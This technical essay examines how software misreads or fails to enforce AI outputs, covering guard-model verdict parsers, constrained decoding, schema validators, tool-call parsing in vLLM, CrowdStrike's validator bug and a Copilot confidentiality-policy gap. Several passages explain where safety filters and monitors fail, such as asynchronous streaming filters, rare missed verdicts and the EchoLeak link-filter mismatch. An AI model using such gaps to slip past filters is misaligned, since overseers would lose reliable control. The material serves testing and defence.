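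Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how the method of extracting verdicts affects models' scores. Each pair in their test consists of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the flawed version and clears the repaired one. The researchers scored the same outputs from 68 models twice, once with a parser that read the verdict line and once with a language model that read the whole analysis. They used three different language models as readers. The median change in the share of correct pairs was 0.001, though individual changes ranged from −0.11 to +0.17.

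The large changes had a few specific causes, one of which was formatting. Ministral-3-8B put its verdict in bold, and the parser missed 14.1% of the model's verdicts because it wasn't written to handle asterisks. A more tolerant parser missed 0.5% and raised the model's score from 0.083 to 0.114, which means the original score was more than a quarter too low.

Another cause was a conflict between the model's verdict and its analysis. A version of gpt-oss-20b altered to stop it refusing requests wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs. It scored 0.006 based on the verdict line, but the readers often found a different conclusion in its analysis, and it scored between 0.16 and 0.18 based on their verdicts. The higher score may better reflect what the model can detect, but a product that acts on the verdict line would get the lower one.

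The model that reads the verdicts can also misread them. One of the three readers, gpt-oss-120b, typically agreed with 96.8% of a model's verdict lines. Nearly all its disagreements turned "not vulnerable" into "vulnerable", and they cut GPT-5.2's score from 0.111 to 0.064. GPT-5.2 called the repaired function "not vulnerable" in only about 16% of pairs, so a small number of misreadings removed a large share of its correct answers. A filter that rarely flags anything has the same weakness, because a few misread flags can be a large share of its total.

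These results probably come from the easiest conditions for extracting a verdict. The prompt required an exact verdict line, and the task was to find flaws in code, which gives a model less reason to refuse than reading harmful text does.

### Checks that exposed the errors

To check that they are reading the verdict in the right place, Zhang and colleagues now add up the probabilities of the two labels at the token they read. The sum should be close to 1. In the invented example, it is 0.00003 at the first token, which shows that the software is reading the wrong place. The check requires access to token probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the verdict is correct, because a guard can assign a high probability to the wrong label.

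Counting verdicts can reveal that some were lost or misread. Aamir and Bin Adil found their bug because the results were impossible. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters had apparently answered every trivia question correctly on the first attempt, but they had read transcripts in which it settled on a wrong answer. Testers should also suspect a bug when a content filter blocks nothing in a test full of harmful prompts.

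Zero accuracy in one category can also be a sign of a parser failure. In *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a study of how language models classify security logs, measured accuracy was 0% for three types of attack, in a pattern consistent with such a failure. Each type had at most eight examples, too few to show exactly how often the parser failed. A tester who looked no further might have concluded that the model couldn't recognise those attacks.

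Testers can also track the share of unreadable outputs. Ayyagari stopped a run if that share went above 1%, and *Aletheia* recommends publishing the share of readable verdicts beside the score. An overall figure isn't enough, because the failures may be concentrated in a few prompts. In Ayyagari's pilot, most prompts kept at least nine of their ten verdicts. Since 24% of all verdicts were missing, the other prompts must have lost more than a third of theirs on average.

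*AgentJudgeBench* left out its unreadable verdicts partly because they were spread evenly across difficulty levels and task structures. Leaving them out could still bias the results if they were more common for bad tool calls than for good ones. A filter's tester should at least compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, the comparison that revealed the gap in the Granite guard's results.

Reading raw outputs can catch errors that leave the totals looking plausible. An impossible count can also reveal a parser failure, as it did with the CORRECT bug, so *When the Ruler is Broken* goes too far in calling reading raw outputs the only way to detect one. But a random sample, such as the 100 judged outputs that Broadwater read, will usually miss a rare error, just as a small test misses rare inputs. Rare verdicts therefore need to be sampled separately, and in their pilot Aamir and Bin Adil read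 every RETRACTED or UNCLEAR case. They had also kept all the transcripts, so after fixing the parser they could regrade everything in minutes rather than the hours needed to generate new answers.

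## What a valid structured output does not guarantee

A shop can pay money it doesn't owe even when a parser reads every field of a refund order correctly. Before the shop pays, the text must parse, the fields must match the schema, the values must be true, and the shop's rules must allow the payment. Each of these outputs about the broken kettle fails a different one of these requirements.

| Output | Problem | What can catch it |
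|---|---|---|
| `{"action": "refund", "order_id": 4417, "amount": 39.90` | The closing brace is missing | Any JSON parser |
| `{"action": "refund", "order_id": "4417", "amount": 39.90}` | The order number is text, but the schema requires a number | A schema check |
| `{"action": "refund", "order_id": 4417, "amount": 93.90}` | The kettle cost 39.90 | A comparison with the order |
| `{"action": "refund", "order_id": 4417, "amount": 39.90}` | The shop has already refunded this order | A look at the payment records |

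The last output is identical to a correct one, so no check on the output alone can catch the problem. Constrained decoding can prevent the missing brace and the quoted order number, but not the wrong price or the second refund, because it uses only the schema and the text generated so far.

### How constrained decoding works

Before the model starts writing, a software library converts the schema into rules about what may follow what. It then repeats these steps for every token:

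1. The library uses the text so far to work out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The library sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (masking).
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalization).
5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text, or stops if that token marks the end.

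Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express masking and renormalization in one formula. For a token s that the schema allows,

`P′(s) = P(s)/Z`

where P(s) is the model's own probability for the token and Z is the sum of those probabilities over all allowed tokens. For a forbidden token, P′(s) is 0.

Suppose a guard model has to fill in a verdict field, and each possible answer is a single token. The model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.70, "safe" 0.18 and "unsafe" 0.12. If the schema allows only "safe" and "unsafe", their total probability, Z, is 0.30, and dividing by Z raises their probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. At temperature zero the guard returns "safe", and the program that receives this verdict can't distinguish it from a "safe" to which the model gave a probability of 0.99.

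A schema that also allowed "unclear" would preserve the uncertainty. Software with access to the probabilities can also record Z. A value far below 1 means the model, without the schema, would probably have written something the schema forbids.

Masking can also change a number. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the correct answer is 89000 but the model would write it as 89,000. If the schema requires a plain integer, the library blocks the comma. The model may then add another zero and produce 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

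### Schemas that a library accepts but does not enforce

JSON Schema has dozens of features, and most libraries support only some of them. When a schema contains an unsupported feature, a library can reject the schema or ignore the feature. If the shop's schema sets a maximum refund of 500 and the library ignores maximums, the model can still write 5000, and the shop gets no error.

Geng and colleagues define three kinds of coverage:

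- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a library accepts without an error or a crash.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the outputs in an experiment conform to the schema.
- True coverage is the share for which the library's rules match the schema exactly, so that they allow every conforming output and block every other.

Testing can't establish true coverage, because a schema usually allows infinitely many outputs. Empirical coverage can overstate it, since models often produce conforming output without help. Geng and colleagues also divide empirical coverage by declared coverage to get a compliance rate, an estimate of how reliable a library is once it has accepted a schema. The table gives their results for a set of simple function calls and for large, complex schemas from GitHub.

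| System | Compliance, function calls | Accepted, hard GitHub schemas | Conforming, hard GitHub schemas | Compliance, hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 97% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 96% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI's service | 100% | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service rejected 91% of the hard schemas, but its outputs conformed to every schema it accepted. It also used a different model from the open-source libraries, so its share of conforming outputs isn't directly comparable with theirs. Outlines had a low compliance rate mainly because it exceeded the test's 40-second time limit, which a developer would at least notice.

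Failures that raise no error are more dangerous. Of the 45 categories in the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar failed to process a schema in only 3 but allowed forbidden output in 38. Guidance failed to process a schema in 25 categories and allowed forbidden output in 1. A developer who chose the library with the fewest error messages would have chosen the one that most often failed to enforce the schema. Libraries can also be too strict. Llamacpp blocked valid output in 18 categories.

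These figures come from early 2025 versions of the libraries. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, later tested Outlines and XGrammar with five small models on 14 hand-designed tasks. Every constrained output conformed, compared with 79% to 100% of unconstrained outputs. But these tasks are a much easier test than thousands of schemas from real software, so the result doesn't show that the libraries now enforce everything they accept.

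Hosted services have gaps too. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, the company's service rejects schemas with number ranges or text lengths, as Bedrock does. But most of Anthropic's code libraries remove such limits before sending the schema and put them in the field's description instead. Some of these libraries then check the reply against the original schema. With a library that doesn't, the shop's maximum refund would be only a hint to the model.

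Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of fixed values, so a program that expects "Full refund" may receive "Full Refund". A worse problem occurs when the developer can't list a field's keys in advance, as with a set of refunds keyed by order number. The Python and TypeScript libraries send this field as an object with no permitted keys, so Claude can only return `{}`, which is valid JSON but contains none of the refunds.

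### Valid outputs with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often models fill a schema with the correct values. The researchers work at JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, is one of the 21 they tested and ranks sixth overall. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to answer in JSON. The texts came from 5,000 sets of passages, 209 document images and 115 recorded meetings. The models read the images and recordings as transcripts, so the results don't measure vision or hearing.

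The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values that exactly match the reference answer. An output that fails the schema scores zero.

| Source | Best value accuracy | Best model | GPT-5.4, outputs that pass the schema | GPT-5.4, value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 99.97% | 82.5% |
| Images | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 54.6% |
| Audio transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 18.0% |

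Across all three sources, GPT-5.4 had a JSON pass rate of 99.3%, the highest of any model. But only 46.9% of its responses were correct in every value, and that figure excludes the audio transcripts, on which no model got more than 0.9% of responses fully right. Fully correct responses are rarer than correct values because one wrong value is enough to make a response incorrect. If a response has four values and each is independently right 82.5% of the time, all four are right 46% of the time.

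Exact matching understates how accurate the models are. A model that writes "United States" where the reference answer has "American" gets no credit for that value. Correct items in a different order from the reference also count as errors, even if the order doesn't matter. One published example has a free-text field for the model's reasoning, and by the paper's definition a fully correct response has to match that text word for word. Under a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words, the best model on audio transcripts scores 46% instead of 24%. Strict scoring therefore explains some of the gap on long transcripts, but much of it remains.

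Some valid outputs are plainly wrong. In one meeting about a new product, the participants gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", which every schema check would accept.

In the main test, the models saw the schema only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also had the providers' services enforce it, using three models and the 115 audio transcripts. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the outputs that passed, calculated by dividing value accuracy by the pass rate.

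| Model | Pass rate, prompt only → enforced | Value accuracy | Value accuracy of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 28% → 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 25% → 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 21% → 21% |

Enforcement raised the pass rate of the two Gemini models and lowered GPT-5.4's, but the outputs that passed were about as accurate as before. GPT-5.4's drop amounts to about seven transcripts, and the paper doesn't explain it. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per output, since a JSON object cut off at the limit is incomplete.

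Enforcing a schema can correct a value when only its type is wrong. Two of the small models in Chavan's test wrote prices from a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With the schema enforced, they wrote 4.98, and their score on the task rose from 0 to 100%. Enforcement didn't help when a model left out part of the task. The smallest model was asked to search the web and then send an email, but it only ever called the search function. The schema allowed this because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

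### Whether enforced formats make answers worse

Enforcement seems to have left accuracy unchanged in that comparison, but researchers disagree about whether this holds in general. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found large accuracy losses in models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a user's device. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output conformed to the schema, whether Ray enforced it or only described the format in the prompt. But 91.5% of the entries were correct with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% with enforcement. All 104 wrong entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

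Ray also tested three models on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But the 19.7% includes correct answers inside JSON that a program couldn't have used. When only usable outputs count, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, which is within the margin of error. The change varied widely by model. The two Qwen models lost 6 and 13 points, while SmolLM2, which produced valid JSON only about half the time without enforcement, gained about 16.

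Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking itself doesn't cause such losses. Suppose the correct answer is a sequence of T tokens, all of which the schema allows. At each step, renormalization divides the probability of the next correct token by a Z that is at most 1. The probability of the whole answer therefore becomes

`P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)`

which is never lower than P(answer). The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Someone who would accept 89,000 for 89000 could still see accuracy fall.

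Nguyen and colleagues report that, in tests of ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and required format. Some of the gain came from extra information in the constraints that a company won't always have, such as the exact number of letters in the answer. Geng and colleagues tested four constrained-decoding libraries on three reasoning tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All four were at least as accurate as the unconstrained model, and the largest gain was about 4 points.

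The proof makes Ray's calendar result harder to explain. The outputs were already valid without enforcement, so a mask that allows every valid output couldn't have made them less accurate if the prompt was the same. Either something else differed between the two runs, or the decoder blocked some valid outputs, perhaps because of their spacing or field order. Ray didn't identify the cause but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which software ran the model. Whatever the cause, a company using the same software would get the same wrong calendar entries, so it should compare accuracy with and without enforcement on its own task.

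Both papers support letting a model reason in ordinary text before the constraints begin. In a smaller test by Ray with four models, accuracy was 26.8% when the schema had room only for the answer, 36.5% when it also had a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the model solved the task freely before putting the answer into JSON. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on word puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 90% when it reasoned freely first, although the JSON results varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-8B, however, did better when it reasoned inside JSON.

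Some current services already separate the two stages. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's page, the schema constrains Claude's final output but not its thinking. When thinking is off, developers can still accidentally make the model answer before it explains. Anthropic's service writes required fields before optional ones, so a required answer comes before an optional explanation even if the schema lists the explanation first. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field can also make Claude refuse the request. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

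### Refusals, cut-off outputs and retries

Even a service that enforces a schema can return output that doesn't match it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the reasons a response can end, which the service reports in the `stop_reason` field. One reason is a refusal, which arrives with the normal success code, so software that checks only for error codes will treat it as an answer.

| What happened | stop_reason | What the program receives | What Anthropic recommends |
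|---|---|---|---|
| The model or a safety filter refused | "refusal" | Text that may not match the schema | Usually, try another Claude model |
| The output reached its length limit | "max_tokens" | An output that may be incomplete | Retry with a higher limit |
| The conversation filled the model's memory | "model_context_window_exceeded" | An output that may be incomplete | Treat it as cut off |
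| The model ended its turn without writing anything | "end_turn" | Nothing | Fix the message history, or ask the model to continue |

As with unreadable verdicts, the same request will probably fail again if repeated, and Anthropic warns against resending an empty response. A program that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing brackets could do more damage. If the shop asked for a list of twelve refunds and the output stopped after seven, the repaired list would be valid, but five customers would not get their refunds.

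Companies that don't use constrained decoding often put the schema in the prompt, validate the output and retry if validation fails. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied this method with nine models in August 2026. Each model answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema. After a failure, the software sent the model the error message and let it try again, up to three times.

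| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | JSON inside a formatted code block |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | JSON inside a formatted code block |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 3.5% to 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form |

The retries fixed most failures, and 948 of 973 runs finished all three steps, but Claude Haiku 4.5 needed an average of 9.4 attempts for each finished run. Three would have been enough if every output had been valid.

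Error messages can also mislead the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 began every first attempt with the marks that open a code block, which the JSON parser couldn't read. When Verma removed the marks from all 681 such failures in the study and validated the contents again, only 48% passed. Most of the others had a field that was too long, but the original error message had covered only the parsing problem. In all 24 cases where Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of retries, the same field was too long on every attempt, and in 23 of them the model received an error about the length only once. Removing the marks before validation would have produced a more useful message, although Verma didn't test whether the model would then have succeeded.

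A validator can also reject a correct value. Verma's schema required every identifier to start with a letter, but one entity's name was a street address, and a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`. The model could satisfy the rule by adding a word in front, but the schema didn't specify which word, so two runs might give the same building different identifiers.

A retry loop stops at the first valid output, whether or not it is true. If a schema requires a purchase date and the customer's message doesn't contain one, the model can pass only by making one up. If the schema allows an empty value, the model can pass without inventing a date.

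### What checks on meaning can add

Companies that use structured outputs still need their own checks on values and permissions. AWS advertises the feature on Bedrock as removing "the need for custom parsing and validation logic", which may be true of the structure. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four open models on 300 invented restaurant orders. For some orders, the model should have refused or asked a question, because the item wasn't on the menu or conflicted with the customer's diet. With the schema enforced, every output from all four models conformed to it.

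| Model | Fully correct | Accepted an order it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 41.7% |

"Fully correct" is a strict standard here, because leaving out a default size counts as an error. The cases also contain far more allergies and missing items than ordinary orders do. But accepting an order that the restaurant should refuse is a serious error by any standard. Enforcing the schema reduced these errors in the two smallest models, from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma. It made no significant difference to the other two.

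Li recommends checking each order against the menu and safety rules and, if a check fails, asking the customer. This would stop the burger with pineapple that Qwen3 accepted, because the menu has no such option. It would also stop cheese sauce for a customer who avoids dairy, but only if the model recorded the restriction in the order.

Some errors look like ordinary orders. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3 ordered avocado on both. The restaurant sells that combination, so no menu rule can reject it. The restaurant could show the order to the customer before charging for it.

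When a model extracts data from a document, software can check whether each value appears in the source. This check would have caught the "25 to 35" age range if that phrase appeared nowhere in the transcript. But it would miss a number copied from the wrong place, such as the delivery charge instead of the price. A search for exact matches would also reject a correct date that the model had reformatted.

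Rules that compare fields can catch contradictions within an output, but JSON Schema cannot express many of these rules. Verma's validator checked, for example, that the stated number of facts matched the number listed. It found no contradictions, though it skipped these checks on outputs that had already failed an earlier check.

For the kettle, the shop can avoid most of these problems by asking the model for less. The schema doesn't need to include the amount, because the payment program can read what the customer paid from the order. The program should also confirm that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in. If the model swaps two digits and writes 4471, that may well be someone else's order. The program should then check that the shop hasn't already refunded the order and that its rules still allow a refund, and send the request to an employee if either check fails.

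## When the checker and the receiving program treat data differently

A shop can pay the wrong refund even after a validator approves the right one. Suppose the model's refund order contains `"amount": 3990`. If the validator reads this as cents, it approves a refund of $39.90. If the payment program reads it as whole dollars, the shop pays $3,990. Each program follows its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would find no fault.

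A check protects the program behind it only if four conditions hold. The shop could break any of them by accident.

| Condition | How the shop could break it |
|---|---|
| The check and the program interpret the data in the same way | One reads the amount as cents, the other as dollars |
| Both work with the same fields | The validator accepts a field that the payment program never receives |
| The check covers every path to the program | Orders from the phone app go straight to the payment program |
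| The check finishes before the program acts | The payment program pays while the validator is still working |

Companies have documented failures of all four kinds.

### Tool calls that disappeared

Assistants often act through tool calls, structured outputs that name a function and give its arguments, such as a refund function and an order number. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models. In 2025 an engineer used it to run Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, and tested how well the model made tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service on the same 4,000 requests.

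| Run | Tool calls recorded | Failed validation | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The first run on vLLM produced 218 valid calls, but the engineer expected more than 1,200. The validator rejected only 30 calls. About a thousand more replies ended as ordinary text than on Moonshot's service, and the validator had nothing to check in those replies. In the shop, the assistant might write that it would refund the kettle without issuing a refund order.

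On such a server, a chat template turns the list of messages into one text, the model continues that text, and a parser looks for tool calls in the result. The engineer found two faults in how vLLM and the template worked together, and one in the parser.

The most damaging fault was that vLLM dropped the `add_generation_prompt` option, which adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and raised no error. For security, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function lists by name, and Moonshot's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options. Without the marker, the prompt ended right after the user's message, and the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

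The engineer found the cause by building the text outside vLLM and sending it to the model directly, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot then listed the option by name. It is hard to say which program had the bug, because vLLM's rule was deliberate and Moonshot's function worked with any caller that passed every option.

Empty text fields caused another fault. When an assistant's turn consists only of a tool call, its text field can be an empty string. vLLM converted this string into a list containing one empty piece of text, to give all messages the same internal form. Kimi's template could handle only strings, so it printed the list itself into the conversation, as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. These characters then appeared in the conversation history as if the model had written them. Moonshot changed the template to accept both strings and lists.

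Some function calls reached the parser but were lost because it couldn't read their identifiers. Kimi's format gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and the parser took the function's name from between the full stop and the colon. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead. The parser then stopped with an error because there was no full stop, and the otherwise valid call was discarded.

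Moonshot's engineers say the model often copies such short forms from the conversation history, where another system has written identifiers in its own style. Moonshot's service renames all the old identifiers before the model reads them, and the engineers advise other hosts to do the same. The vLLM engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser, which is fairly safe here because the parser can check that the name it extracts belongs to a function in the request.

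The repairs raised the number of valid calls more than fourfold. vLLM's table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 errors, but its text gives 971 and 316. The totals also differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the figures may come from separate runs. In both sets, about three quarters of the calls were valid. By the test's standard, the model made 85% of the calls it should have made, and 82% of its calls came at the right time.

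Two plausible quality measures would not have shown the improvement. The share of recorded calls that passed validation fell from 88% in the first run to 76% after the repairs, because the first run counted only the few calls that the parser had found. vLLM also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925% for the repaired version, but this is the share of requests that finished (3,997 of 4,000). The replies in the first run also add up to 3,997.

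At least some of the remaining errors were calls to functions that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the functions in the request. vLLM had no such component at the time, though Moonshot was working with its developers to add one. Moonshot's zero errors therefore came from the model and the service together, and a company that downloads the model doesn't get the service.

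### Tests for model hosts

Other companies that host Kimi models have had similar trouble. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, describes user complaints about odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of them to wrong settings for how the model picks tokens. Its own service now enforces the correct settings when the model reasons before answering, and checks that the customer's software correctly returns the model's earlier reasoning.

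This didn't explain everything. On one benchmark, Moonshot saw a stark difference between its own service and other hosts, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. The company gives no figures for their size. It worries that users can't tell a weak model from a faulty installation, so it has published tests to help them.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Settings check | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings |
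| OCRBench, reading text in images | Basic faults in image handling, within about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Faults in how the host prepares images for the model |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Errors that show up only in long outputs |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or with invalid arguments |
| SWE-bench, programming tasks | Failures over a complete task with many steps |

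A host must pass the settings check before the other tests begin. One full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. The mathematics test is long because short tests can miss quantization losses and errors in the server's memory of earlier tokens. Moonshot has not released the programming test, which needs a separate protected environment.

The company also gives hosts early access to new models and plans to publish a leaderboard of their results. It competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in how they score. But anyone can run the published tests.

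A shop that tests its assistant on Moonshot's service and then moves to a cheaper host should run Moonshot's tests and repeat its own, even if both services offer a model with the same name. Moonshot's tests would find a missing marker in the chat template, but they don't cover the shop's refund function. A shop that uses an open guard model should also retest it after changing hosts, because its verdicts depend on how the server builds its prompt.

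### A field that every test skipped

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a validator and a receiving program that worked with different numbers of fields.

CrowdStrike's software compares events on a computer with rules that describe signs of an attack. The company sends out new rules as data, so it can respond to new attacks without replacing the program. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of rule. The file that defined this type listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20.

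The validator checked new rules against the definition file, so a rule that used the 21st input passed. The interpreter, the part of the program that applies the rules, received only 20 inputs. When a rule required it to compare the 21st, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch stayed hidden for about five months because every earlier rule had a wildcard for the last input, input 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists a first release on March 5 and three more in April, all of which worked. On July 19 the company released two new rules, and one of them required a specific value for that input.

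CrowdStrike's tests had the same gap. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field, and the stress test used a rule that matched any value. More tests like these would also have passed, and so would more releases with a wildcard in that field. The shop could make the same mistake with an optional currency field. If every test order leaves the field empty, nobody will find out that the payment program ignores it until a customer pays in another currency.

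CrowdStrike listed six findings, each with at least one repair.

| What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the inputs in the definition with those in the program | The build tools now compare them |
| The interpreter didn't check the length of the list before reading from it | It now checks, and the program supplies all 21 inputs |
| The tests used only wildcards in the last field | Automated tests now use a specific criterion in every field |
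| The validator relied on the definition file | New checks reject rules that need more inputs than the program supplies |
| CrowdStrike didn't test every new rule in the interpreter | It now tests every new rule before release |
| New rules went out without stages | CrowdStrike now releases them to one group of computers at a time |

Several of these repairs could each have prevented the crash. Testing every rule in the interpreter is the most general, because nobody has to guess beforehand which assumption is wrong. A validator contains its own description of what the receiving program accepts, and that description can be wrong.

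While the new checks were still reaching customers, CrowdStrike made the validator accept only wildcards for input 21, so that new rules would be safe for computers that still had the old program. A validator has to accept only data that every version of the receiving program in use can handle. If the shop adds a field to its refund orders, for example, last year's version of its phone app may not be able to read them.

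The most general repair is for the shop to send test orders through the payment program itself, in a mode that moves no money. The shop can also have the validator pass on its parsed fields, so that the payment program doesn't parse the text again. One program could still treat an amount in cents as dollars, which a field name such as `amount_cents` would help prevent.

### Releasing a change in stages

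Under CrowdStrike's new system, an update that passes a small first trial goes to larger and larger groups of computers. After each step, the company waits and checks for crashes, slow performance and jumps in false alarms. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the update. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

The July update would probably not have spread far under this system, because it crashed a computer at the next event the new rule had to examine. Failures of a content filter are often harder to see. Suppose a new filter runs on 1% of the invented product's 1,000,000 daily requests, or 10,000 requests. If the update raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9.2%, as in the earlier example, the filter will flag about 920 of these requests a day instead of 100, and anyone watching the count will notice the increase.

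A drop in detection is much harder to see. The same 10,000 requests contain about two harmful ones, too few to show the share caught falling from 75% to 37%. Collecting 100 harmful requests would take about 50 days, and someone would still have to find the ones the filter missed. The company therefore needs to run a labelled set of harmful prompts through the new filter before the first stage.

A trial can also miss errors on rare forms. If such a form crashes the filter, one appearance is enough to reveal the error, but if the filter returns a wrong verdict, the error may go unnoticed.

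### Confidential email in two folders

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches and summarises a company's emails, documents and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a since-repaired flaw in which a link filter and the program that displayed Copilot's replies recognised different forms of link. In a simpler fault in early 2026, a check that worked in other folders had no effect in two of them.

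Companies can label an email or file as confidential and set a data-loss-prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how this should work. Its author sent a labelled email about a fictional Project Bunny and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Microsoft had fixed the code error for that customer before this test.

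Customers first reported the fault on January 21, 2026. Copilot was processing labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the policy. Microsoft's advisory of February 3 blamed a "code issue". Other folders seem to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that the sent messages presumably contained whole threads, including emails the user had received. Microsoft was distributing a fix by February 10 and expected to finish by February 24.

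In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson says the fault gave no one access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson adds that access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", although Copilot should have excluded the content.

The claim about access is plausible, since the users had written these messages themselves. But the policy is supposed to keep confidential text out of Copilot even when the person asking has permission to read it. Once Copilot has summarised a confidential draft, for example, its author can paste the summary into an unlabelled document. It is also odd to describe the policies as intact when Copilot didn't follow them in two folders, even if the settings were unchanged.

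Access rights can be a weak limit. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts consulted for *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) consider the amount of material employees can access a problem in itself.

A writer at Office365ITPros asks how Microsoft tests its software, because confidential messages regularly end up in Sent Items and the folder seems easy to test. The writer didn't know at the time whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change.

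This kind of fault can be easy to test for, because a check that never runs fails every time. One labelled message in each folder would be enough to find such a gap, whereas finding a rare form of input may take thousands of random samples. Listing all the paths is harder, since five folders, three kinds of item and four applications already make 60 combinations, and every new feature can add more.

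*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes a practical version of this test, in which administrators ask Copilot the same question before and after turning on the DLP policy and compare the answers. The tutorial also covers places where labelled material can still appear when the policy is working, such as citations.

Users are unlikely to notice such a fault, because an answer based on a confidential email looks like any other. Microsoft has since told administrators about a standard message that users see when a policy restricts the content Copilot can use. The message appears only when the policy takes effect, so users would not see it if the policy missed a folder. A safer design would run the check just before text enters the model's prompt, because text from every folder passes through that step.

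### Filtering a reply in pieces

Even a check that covers every path can come too late. Many products stream their replies so that users don't have to wait for the full text. The output filter can either check each piece before the user sees it or run while the text is already being displayed.

Microsoft and AWS hold the text back by default until the filter has checked it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming* and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Both also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the rest of the reply, but the user already has the beginning. AWS doesn't support masking personal details in this mode. Masking would often come too late, because the user could already have read the name.

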